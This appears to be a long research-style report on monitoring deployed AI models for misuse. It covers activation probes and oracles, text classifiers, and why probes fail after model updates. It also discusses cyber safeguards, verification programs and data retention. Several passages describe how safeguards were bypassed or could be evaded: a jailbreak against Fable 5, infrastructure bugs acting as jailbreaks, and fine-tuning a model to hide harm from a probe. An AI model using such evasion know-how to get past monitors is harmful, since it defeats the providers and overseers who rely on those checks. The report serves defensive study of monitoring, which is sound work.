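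An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have poor features for rare harms, since it saw few examples of them. Bricken and colleagues got better results after adding biology text, but they had to know in advance that biology mattered. Comparing many features also produces false positives. Suppose an analyst compares 512,000 features between two groups of accounts that do not differ, and counts a difference as notable if it would arise by chance only 1% of the time. About 5,120 features would look notable.

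Analysts have already made discoveries of this kind using methods that summarize the text, such as Anthropic's account summaries and Clio's cluster summaries. They can read these summaries without first working out what a feature means. To add anything, features would have to reveal something the summaries leave out, perhaps a pattern that runs through many conversations on unrelated subjects.

### Reading intent that the text does not reveal

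A model's written reasoning is useful to a misuse monitor because it often contains the model's interpretation of what the user wants. Written reasoning is becoming less dependable, as OpenAI has acknowledged for GPT-6 Astra. The monitor still has the prompt, the reply and the account's history. But if a model works out what a user is planning without writing it down, that conclusion may appear only in its activations.

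A probe can look only for what its developers trained it to find. An *activation oracle* is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to play the word game Taboo by hinting at a secret word without saying it. The researchers copied activations from the point where the model was about to reply, inserted them into the oracle's prompt, and asked about the model's goal. The oracle identified the game and the secret word, "tree".

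In principle, a reviewer could ask an oracle what the guarded model infers about a user's purpose. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may simply reconstruct the conversation from the activations and answer from that. This is possible because activations contain a lot of information about the words around them, and oracles are usually trained in part to predict the words before or after a set of activations. An oracle that did this would appear to read the model's thoughts, but would in effect be a text classifier working from an incomplete copy of the text.

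*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026), uses a different method, the *Jacobian lens*. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a small change in each input changes each output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small share of a person's mental activity that the person can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

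If the lens showed a concept such as "explosive" while a user discussed garden supplies, an investigator might have reason to look further. This use is hypothetical, since the research is about how models organise concepts rather than catching misuse. The concept could also appear for an innocent reason, such as the model being about to warn the user that some fertilisers can explode.

There is also a limit that no improvement in these methods can remove. Let *U* be the user's intent, *T* everything the guarded model has read and written in the conversation, and *A* its activations. Once the model's weights are fixed, *T* determines *A*. A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

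I(*U*; *A*) ≤ I(*U*; *T*)

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The activations can't contain more information about the user's intent than the full text does. If a burglar and a locksmith send exactly the same words, the model computes exactly the same activations for both.

Information can still be easier to find in activations than in text, as with ciphers that a weaker text classifier can't decode. The text classifier may also have less to work with than the guarded model, for example if it can't read the written reasoning. In both cases, the fair comparison is with a language model that is as capable as the guarded model and reads the same material. An oracle is also a language model, so it doesn't save compute over that text-reading model the way a probe does. Either the oracle or the text-reading model would make more sense for the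 few cases that a monitor needing less compute has already flagged.

The Taboo example is different because training put the secret word, "tree", into the model's weights, so another language model reading the conversation might have no way to identify it. Tillman and Mossing's results fit this distinction. Asking GPT-4o was a strong baseline for detecting harassment and violence, which are visible in the text. Their probes had a much larger advantage in detecting GPT-4o's own false answers, which depend on information inside the model.

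Even that advantage depends on what the probe is compared with. In the five largest of Roy and colleagues' seven models, the probability the model assigned to its own words predicted false answers better than a probe did.

Tillman and Mossing also ran a nearly direct test of whether activations add to reading the text. They asked GPT-4o about a passage, probed its activations before it answered, and trained a classifier on both the answer and the probe's score. The combination did not do substantially better than the stronger of the two alone.

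## What makes these monitors hard to build and keep working?

A monitor learns to recognize misuse from examples, and real examples are hard to find. If one exchange in a million is harmful, staff who read 100,000 randomly chosen exchanges have about a 10% chance of finding a harmful one. They can search banned accounts instead, but those mostly contain kinds of misuse the company already knows how to detect. Examples of the worst harms are also dangerous to collect, because a large set of detailed harmful answers would be useful to an attacker.

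### Small datasets and doubtful labels

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber probes on 3,175 prompts, most of them short: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts, and 41 conversations that turned malicious over several turns. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks, but the conversations were synthetic. The very long prompts in the tests were also synthetic. The researchers had Gemini recall public code related to a short request, then padded the request with that code.

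Synthetic variations enlarge a small collection, but they can also put the same request in both the training and test data. Of 2,147 long attacks, 1,711 contained requests that also appeared in the short training data, so the researchers had to leave them out. The published percentages suggest that the final tests used 231 long attacks and only 61 legitimate security conversations, so one more false flag would raise the false positive rate by 1.6 percentage points.

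The right label for a prompt is often unclear. Kramár and colleagues give "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" as an example of an attack prompt. SQL injection means inserting database commands through a website's input fields, and web security students learn about it as a matter of course. But the researchers' harmless set includes questions from learners on security training platforms. Two experts could reasonably label the same question differently, depending on who they imagine is asking.

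Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of their poor results. If 2% of the "attacks" in a test are really harmless, a perfect monitor will appear to miss 2% of attacks. Their selected probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, in a test set they made by applying a list of jailbreak techniques to every attack in another set. Each wrong label in the original set therefore produced many in the new one.

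Wrong labels matter even more when measuring very low false positive rates. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, and one in 1,000 prompts labelled harmless is really an attack that the monitor catches. Its measured false positive rate will be about 0.2%, twice the true rate.

### Why monitors trained on short chats fail elsewhere

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a monitor is trained on and the data it processes in use. Long inputs, conversations with many turns, and tool use by agents each cause a different kind of shift.

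As described earlier, averaging scores over a long input dilutes a short harmful passage, and taking the maximum gives harmless text more chances to trigger a flag. Kramár and colleagues also note that language models handle long inputs and multi-turn conversations less reliably, so the activations may be a poorer guide there.

Even the researchers' long test prompts cover only one kind of long input, in which an intact harmful request appears at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code. A monitor that finds such a request may still miss a harmful purpose that becomes clear only when several parts of a long document are read together.

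Conversations cause the same problem even when they are short. A user may ask how a system works, then how administrators protect it, then how to get around that protection. The last message looks much worse in light of the earlier ones. The guarded model carries some of that context forward in its activations, but training a probe on single messages does little to teach it to use that context. Training on more conversations would help, provided the harmless ones are realistic. Kramár and colleagues made harmless training conversations by joining single-turn ones together, and a monitor might learn to recognise the joins.

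When a model works as an agent, the text also includes web pages, files and program output that neither the user nor the model wrote. If an administrator asks an agent to examine a server's logs after a break-in, a monitor trained on chats could mistake traces of the attack in the logs for the user's request. A monitor could also miss a harmful task that the agent carries out through a series of commands while the user types only "continue". None of Kramár and colleagues' nine test sets consists of agent sessions, so their results don't show how often either mistake happens.

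### The cost of training on long inputs

Developers can train monitors on the kinds of input that cause trouble, but this is expensive for very long prompts because they produce so many activations. The model in Anthropic's cost estimate has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, and those for a thousand such prompts would take up about 8 terabytes.

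With short prompts, Kramár and colleagues loaded all the training activations into their AI processors' memory once, then used the whole set in each of 1,000 training steps. The activations from long prompts did not fit, even on a large cluster, so training on them cost 22 times as much. The researchers had to move activations in and out of memory throughout training, use smaller batches, and keep a steady mix of short and long prompts. They wrote loading software that used the processors about five times as efficiently.

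The extra resources needed might be manageable for a single probe, but they greatly limit how many designs and random starting points a team can try.

Kramár and colleagues' results suggest that developers could save effort by trying fewer starting points, because the choice of design matters much more. Choosing the best of 100 starting points instead of a typical one lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 points for the median design. With typical starting points, the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a linear probe that averages over all tokens.

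### Running a probe inside a live service

A text classifier can run as a separate service that receives a copy of the conversation, but a probe requires changes to the software that runs the guarded model, because that software normally discards the activations the probe reads. Engineers have to extract the right activations for every token, compute a score, keep a running total for each conversation, and connect the result to something that can stop the reply.

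Building these monitors takes a sizeable team. Kramár and colleagues thank 15 people by name for their work on adding probes to Gemini, and Cunningham and colleagues credit 14 with building the infrastructure for Anthropic's probes and text classifiers. Neither group reports how much time these people spent.

Bugs in this software can also defeat a good monitor. During development and red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the whole system, because testing the classifier alone would not reveal such bugs.

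### What happens when the guarded model changes

Updating the guarded model can change its activations for the same prompts. An existing probe may then receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open-weight models, with about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update.

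Some of the updates quantised the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Tests where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Tests where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all kinds | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
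| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The results also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal data, 36% for those that detect harmful requests, and 8% for those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. These are percentages of tests rather than of monitors, because each monitor was tested at six layers and with five training samples. A developer would use only the layer that worked best.

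After fine-tuning, the models usually still contained the information the probes needed. In a smaller check, Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan also found a repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, so the old probe still works. The repair succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, though he counted it as a success if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. An AUROC of 0.70 would be far too low for a misuse monitor, but for harmful requests, the repaired probes did about as well as the original ones.

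### A good AUROC can hide a broken threshold

AUROC depends only on how a monitor ranks the examples. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but many harmless prompts may now score above the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then at threshold *T*

false positive rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. If an update raises every score by 1, the rate becomes about 9%. If it lowers every score by 1, the rate falls to 0.04%, and the monitor also misses more attacks.

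Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in public models. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the next version of the model. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false positive rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

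In one comparison, the probe became much too lenient when Mistral updated its 7-billion-parameter chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2. The share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have seen little wrong.

Many of the largest changes came from training a base model, which only continues text, to follow instructions. A company that already offers a chat model may have fewer problems, since six of eight updates to models that already had chat training kept the false positive rate within a factor of two. But the data and input format also differed between the two groups, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the type of update.

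A wrong threshold is fairly easy to fix. A developer can keep 1,000 harmless prompts, score them with the updated model, and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report results, this brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Duan's kind of repair did not reliably restore the rate. With one common way of fitting the map, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

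The stored prompts used to set the new threshold have to be trustworthy. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring attacks among the prompts can push it far too high. In Shire and Kim's tests, this left the monitor catching less than 2% of harmful prompts.

### Can a probe move to another model?

According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), replacing a probe requires collecting labelled prompts again, extracting the new model's activations, and refitting the probe. The paper tests whether developers can skip this work by applying a base model's probe directly to two kinds of successor, one that follows instructions and one that has learned from a stronger model's written reasoning. The probes transferred, but Shire and Kim, reviewing tests of this kind, note that transferred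 probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Researchers can also design probes to be portable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* uses a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. It describes each new prompt by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

*r*ₖ = arccos(*x*·*a*ₖ / (‖*x*‖‖*a*ₖ‖))

Here *x* is the list of activations for the new prompt and *a*ₖ is the list for anchor *k*. If an update rotates all the activations together, developers can run the anchors through the new model and get the same angles as before. Real updates do more than rotate the activations, so this method can reduce the need for retraining but can't guarantee that the old probe will work.

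Direct transfer also requires the two models to have activation lists of the same length. Shire and Kim left out the transfer from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the lengths differ, so the old probe would have had the wrong number of weights. A text classifier doesn't have this problem, but it may still need a new threshold or more training if the new model writes differently or can do new kinds of harm.

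### Do the savings justify the upkeep?

For a large service, retraining a probe takes little computation compared with what the probe saves. For a hypothetical service that handles 10 billion tokens a day, the earlier estimates imply that Anthropic's text-only cascade would add about 6.6% to the computation for running the guarded model, and its system with a probe would add about 0.8%. The probe would therefore save the equivalent of running the guarded model on about 580 million tokens a day. Retraining on 3,175 prompts of 10,000 tokens each means running the model on about 32 million tokens, and the probe would save that much computation in less than an hour and a half.

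A service with a thousandth of that traffic would need about eight weeks to recover the same computation, and it might update its model before then. A business that offers hundreds of fine-tuned versions of a model has a similar problem, because each version may need its own checks.

Staff time probably costs more than computation, partly because some earlier red-teaming results no longer apply when a probe is replaced. A company that keeps the same text classifier can rely more on its earlier tests, although it still has to check how the classifier works with a new model. For a large provider that already has engineers and red-teamers, the savings from using probes probably justify the upkeep. A small provider may do better with a text classifier until its traffic grows.

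### What outside researchers can do

Most outside researchers cannot see a company's traffic or a closed model's activations, and they cannot freely publish dangerous test data. Companies have similar reasons for holding back material that others would need to reproduce their work. For example, Kramár and colleagues did not release their improved prompt for generating attacks or the version of Gemini without safety training that they used in grading.

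Open-weight models remove one of these obstacles, because anyone who runs such a model can read its activations. Duan, Shire and Kim all work at universities, and they used public models and collections of harmful and harmless prompts. These resources are enough to compare probe designs, study updates, and find mistakes in common test methods, but they can't provide a flag rate for a company's own customers or show how attackers would respond to a deployed monitor.

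Results from public data can also lead researchers to choose the wrong design. When Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison on Gemma 2 9B with public classification tasks, plain attention probes were among the best, although they had missed most of the long attacks in the Gemini tests. Outside researchers can avoid this mistake, even without real traffic, by building tests that differ from the training data.

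The general findings probably carry over to larger models better than the exact numbers do. Any probe can keep its AUROC while its threshold goes wrong, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked and doesn't change if they all shift by the same amount. It is uncertain how often this happens in a company's largest models, since Shire and Kim tested models with up to about 9 billion parameters and make no claims about deployed systems.

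### Who can monitor an open-weight model?

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor copies that people run themselves, because the prompts, replies and activations stay on their computers. But many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can see the same data as the provider of a closed model. The host can run a text classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard, review accounts, and train its own probes. If it quantises the model to save money, Duan's results suggest that an existing probe will often keep working. If customers upload their own fine-tuned versions, the host should check the probe and its threshold on each version.

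A customer could also fine-tune a model deliberately to evade the probe. Shire and Kim tested such attacks, each meant to hide one category of harm. For one of the three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts without triggering either an AUROC check or a check on the scores of harmless prompts. Testing with a small private set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, revealed the attack, and a host could keep such a set and run it on every uploaded model. Users who object to these checks can move to another host or their own hardware, so the checks protect only the host's service.

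### A checklist for a small project

Suppose a student wants to know whether a probe on a 9-billion-parameter open-weight model could be the first stage of a monitor for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to steal passwords. The probe would check every request and pass suspicious ones to a text classifier. The targets below are illustrative, and the student should set them before seeing any results.

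1. Define the harm in writing. Requests for messages that impersonate a bank to collect passwords count as harmful, and requests for ordinary marketing emails do not. Decide how to label a company's request for a fake phishing email to train its staff.
2. Collect 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless requests for training, with separate sets for validation, setting thresholds and testing. Keep all versions of a request in the same set. Have two people label 300 requests independently, and rewrite the definition if they disagree on more than 15. Then train a simple word-counting classifier. If it is nearly perfect, look for words that give away the labels.
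3. Fine-tune a small text classifier on the same training data. Without this baseline, the student can't tell whether a good result comes from the activations or from easy data.
4. Train a linear probe and an attention probe from several random starting points, and choose the layer on the validation data. Tune both properly. On public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' own linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an earlier probe of the same basic kind reached about 0.95. They blame training settings that they had chosen for larger probes.
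5. Set the probe's threshold so that it passes on 5% of 1,000 harmless requests, and the text classifier's so that it flags 1% of 5,000. At 1%, that means 50 flags, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.3%.
6. Test on shifted data. Put requests inside long documents, spread them over several turns, translate them, and include them in files that an agent reads. Make harmless versions of each kind too. Repeat the tests on a fine-tuned copy of the guarded model, before and after resetting the threshold. Report the miss rate and false positive rate separately for each set.
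7. For each kind of shift, take at least 300 attacks that the text classifier catches and count how many the probe would have passed on to it. If the share is below 90% for any kind, add training examples of that kind and try once more with new test data. If it is still below 90%, stop. A cascade with this probe would lose more than a tenth of the attacks that the text classifier could have caught.

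## What do misuse monitors cost legitimate users?

Misuse monitors place the greatest burden on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, and security professionals are the clearest example. A company may hire a penetration tester to break into its network before a criminal does. The tester looks for a weak point, writes an *exploit* (a program that takes advantage of it), and moves from one machine to the next. A criminal takes the same steps and may ask a model the same questions. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the text of a request can't prove either.

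### Where Anthropic draws the lines

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
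| Benign use | Debugging, installing security patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Even the prohibited category includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software to test whether it works. Anthropic blocks these techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders. Many security firms routinely do high-risk dual-use work, which Anthropic plans to block on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

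Searching for vulnerabilities counts as high-risk dual use if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw, and as low-risk dual use if they could. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because a classifier can't determine from the request how well hidden the flaw will turn out to be. The classification can also change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the *safety margin*, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request now has to look clearly safe to get through. The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work.

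The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks. If a user gets only slightly past the classifiers, the model does something that Anthropic considers very unlikely to be harmful. Without a margin, the same jailbreak could get the model to do something dangerous.

### Why the US government stopped Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the order came from the Department of Commerce.

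The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reported that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

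Anthropic then tested the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. The company had a strong interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's evidence, which Tech Jacks Solutions describes as undisclosed.

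The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right about the technique, an attacker could get the same help from another model, so the classifier adds little protection and nearly all of the burden falls on legitimate users.

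### How much harmless work gets blocked?

Published figures show only indirectly how misuse monitors affect legitimate users. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all subjects, not just cybersecurity, includes correct blocks, and counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If a session had 20 requests, each equally and independently likely to trigger a block, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. That is five times the share of queries that Anthropic's production monitor flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

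*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Artificial Analysis's pre-launch tests, the model handed roughly 8% of benchmark tasks over to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Presumably none of these tasks came from an attacker, so nearly all the handovers were false positives. But benchmarks involve difficult science and programming more often than most people's conversations do.

Neither figure reflects the stricter classifier that Anthropic added in July. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints on Reddit and elsewhere that the filters were blocking many software development tasks. These complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Anthropic had said in June that many users found the safeguards too broad, though it was trying to convince the government that they were strong.

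These complaints came mainly from software developers. For security professionals, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's instructions. An October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, yet Fable 5's list of benign uses includes taking malware apart to see how it works. The four categories therefore describe what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do, but in practice the classifiers block more than that.

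The effect of a block depends on how the user accesses the model. In Anthropic's apps, the user usually gets an answer from an Opus model instead. Through the API, a blocked request gets no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback.

A less dangerous model may need a smaller safety margin. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, and its safeguards trigger less often than Fable 5's. Leaving out those tasks may partly explain why the safeguards trigger less often.

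### Is it worth blocking so much?

The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *M* the damage from answering a harmful request, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less expected damage than answering when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

or, rearranged, when *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*). If answering a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, the company should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that line are harmless, but blocking them is still the right choice.

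This is the main argument for wide blocking when the harm could be catastrophic. There is also a practical argument, which is that a company with a dangerous model and an imprecise classifier can't just switch to a precise one. Anthropic says its very broad biology classifier let people use Fable 5 while researchers worked on a narrower one, and that the alternative was to delay the model. A user who never asks about biology or security is clearly better off with the broad classifier than with no model.

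The argument against wide blocking is that *M* should include only the harm that the block would prevent. If an attacker can switch to another model, so that the block prevents just 1% of the damage, *M* falls from 10,000 times *B* to 100 times *B*, and the company should block only requests with more than about a 1 in 100 chance of being harmful. *B* may also be larger than it looks. Blocking a homework question wastes a minute of the user's time, but blocking a search for flaws in widely used software could leave thousands of systems open to attack.

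Cybersecurity professionals made a similar argument in an open letter on 15 June. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary, the letter argued that the government's order took tools away from defenders while attackers could still use open-weight models without restriction. The letter was about the suspension, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers that block defensive work. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning, and does not try to block all work on finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities because it agrees that such work helps defenders more than attackers.

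The case for blocking is therefore strong for abilities that only the newest models have, and weak for work that many other models can do. Anthropic's categories roughly follow this distinction, but the safety margin also blocks routine work. It is hard to say whether the current margin is too wide, because nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks it prevents or how many flaws it leaves unfixed.

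### Letting verified defenders through

A company can avoid part of this trade-off by finding out who is asking. Suppose 1 in 500 requests for an exploit from the general public is malicious, compared with 1 in 50,000 from vetted penetration testers. If the company blocks requests from any group in which more than 1 in 10,000 is malicious, it should block the public's requests and answer the testers', even if the requests are identical.

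Anthropic does this through its *Cyber Verification Program*. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, covering Mythos models from 5.1 onwards and Opus and Sonnet models from 5.5 onwards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
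| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Main security demands | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

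Individuals must prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants for Red Team Access also need evidence of their work, which for a testing firm could be a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. All tiers still prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block some permitted work. Approval has no effect on the biology safeguards.

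OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which launched in June 2026 and later gained two access tiers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for verified defensive work. Daybreak Red does the same for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, and also gives users access to models specialised for cybersecurity. Blue users normally keep the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI added later. Anthropic instead offers its strongest cyber models in every tier and adjusts the safeguards for each tier.

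Both programmes exclude some legitimate defenders. An independent researcher who writes exploits can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, because individuals qualify only for the lowest tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, membership or vulnerability credit must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent reference or other proof of its work. People on free plans can't apply.

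Anthropic may also turn down organisations because of the country they work in, since a government could force them to hand over their access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions are reasonable, but the country restriction can also exclude legitimate users, such as a hospital's security team. Businesses can't yet use the programme for products that let their own customers give the model instructions.

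### What happens when someone steals a trusted account?

Verification makes an account more valuable to a thief, because the model refuses fewer of its requests. The ShinyHunters affiliates described earlier used one victim's API key for about three weeks. Keys that expire every seven days would have forced them to steal several keys, but some of the group's attacks took only hours, so expiry would not have stopped those attacks. Anthropic's console requires the two higher tiers to turn API keys off altogether.

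Even without a theft, an approved employee could misuse the account, or an approved firm could quietly resell access, as the biology platform described earlier did with ordinary accounts. Anthropic limits the number of users in the higher tiers and requires separate approval before a firm can use its access to serve customers. OpenAI relies partly on its contract, which makes customers liable, without the usual limits, for third parties' claims if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms. That gives firms a good reason to guard their credentials, but it does not help OpenAI notice a theft.

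To notice unusual activity on an account, the provider has to compare it with the account's normal activity. Anthropic therefore requires members of its programme to let it keep their data by default, which some of them have good reasons to refuse.

### Who keeps the conversations?

Banks, hospitals and law firms often handle information they are not allowed to share with outsiders. Many buy zero data retention, so the provider can run classifiers on each request as it arrives but keeps no record to investigate afterwards.

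Since June 2026, Anthropic has not offered zero data retention as standard on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six as of November 2026: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic keeps prompts to these models and their replies for at least 30 days, then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer.

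Anthropic wants the stored conversations for offline monitoring. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

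Many customers objected, and Anthropic now lets eligible organisations use Fable with zero data retention. By default, it still retains data for thirty days. The exemption covers only an organisation's own internal business and lasts for a limited time, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The real-time classifiers also keep running. These limits make the change narrower than the reversal described in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

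An organisation with such an exemption can also join the Cyber Verification Program and keep zero data retention. Its users then face weaker safeguards, and Anthropic has no stored text to examine if something goes wrong, so safety depends largely on the customer's own security.

The exemption is meant to last until a new system is ready. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers will be able to store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems will analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The company began planning a gradual release for autumn 2026.

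This arrangement should work well when the customer is the victim, for example when a thief is using a bank's account. It looks weaker when the customer is the culprit, because the flag may go to the people misusing the model. Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how it would handle such cases.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which also analyses conversations that the customer stores or encrypts. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the activity and can take action, but its staff do not see the text. Customers can choose to share the text if they appeal.

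OpenAI still stores logs for up to 30 days by default. Even for customers with zero data retention, it reserves the right to keep and read flagged content from particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It must notify the customer in writing first.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since announced a new system that brings the two approaches much closer.

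### Could a provider keep only the scores?

Gogia also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some data. The smallest useful record might be a single probe score for each exchange, kept with the time and the account while the provider deletes the text.

Suppose, for example, that a monitor flags 5% of an attacker's exchanges and 0.05% of an ordinary user's, with each exchange flagged independently. A provider that looked for accounts with at least three flags in 100 exchanges would identify 88% of such attackers and only about 1 in 50,000 ordinary users, without storing anything they wrote.

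But a penetration tester whose legitimate questions also trigger the monitor 5% of the time would have the same 88% chance of attracting attention. The provider can't tell the tester from the attacker by their scores, and it no longer has any text to check. It would have to ask the customer for an explanation or rely on verification. It also couldn't summarise what the account had been doing, or run a better classifier on old conversations after discovering a new kind of misuse.

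Scores reveal some private information too. A sudden run of high biology scores from a drug company could hint at a secret project. Keeping the activations instead would preserve more evidence, but also much of what the customer wanted deleted.

None of this depends on using a probe, since a provider could store a text classifier's scores in the same way.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how much misuse a provider could find from stored scores alone. OpenAI's system comes closest, but it still analyses the full text and only limits who can see it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted when the system was announced that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false positives. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its work on private infrastructure, calls the field an open area and lists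 appeals among the remaining challenges.

A provider that stores conversations could run the test now. It could mix accounts that investigators have already banned with legitimate accounts that often trigger the monitor, then give a new team of investigators only the scores. The number of banned accounts the team found and the number of legitimate users it accused would show how much less accurate investigations would be if the provider deleted the text.
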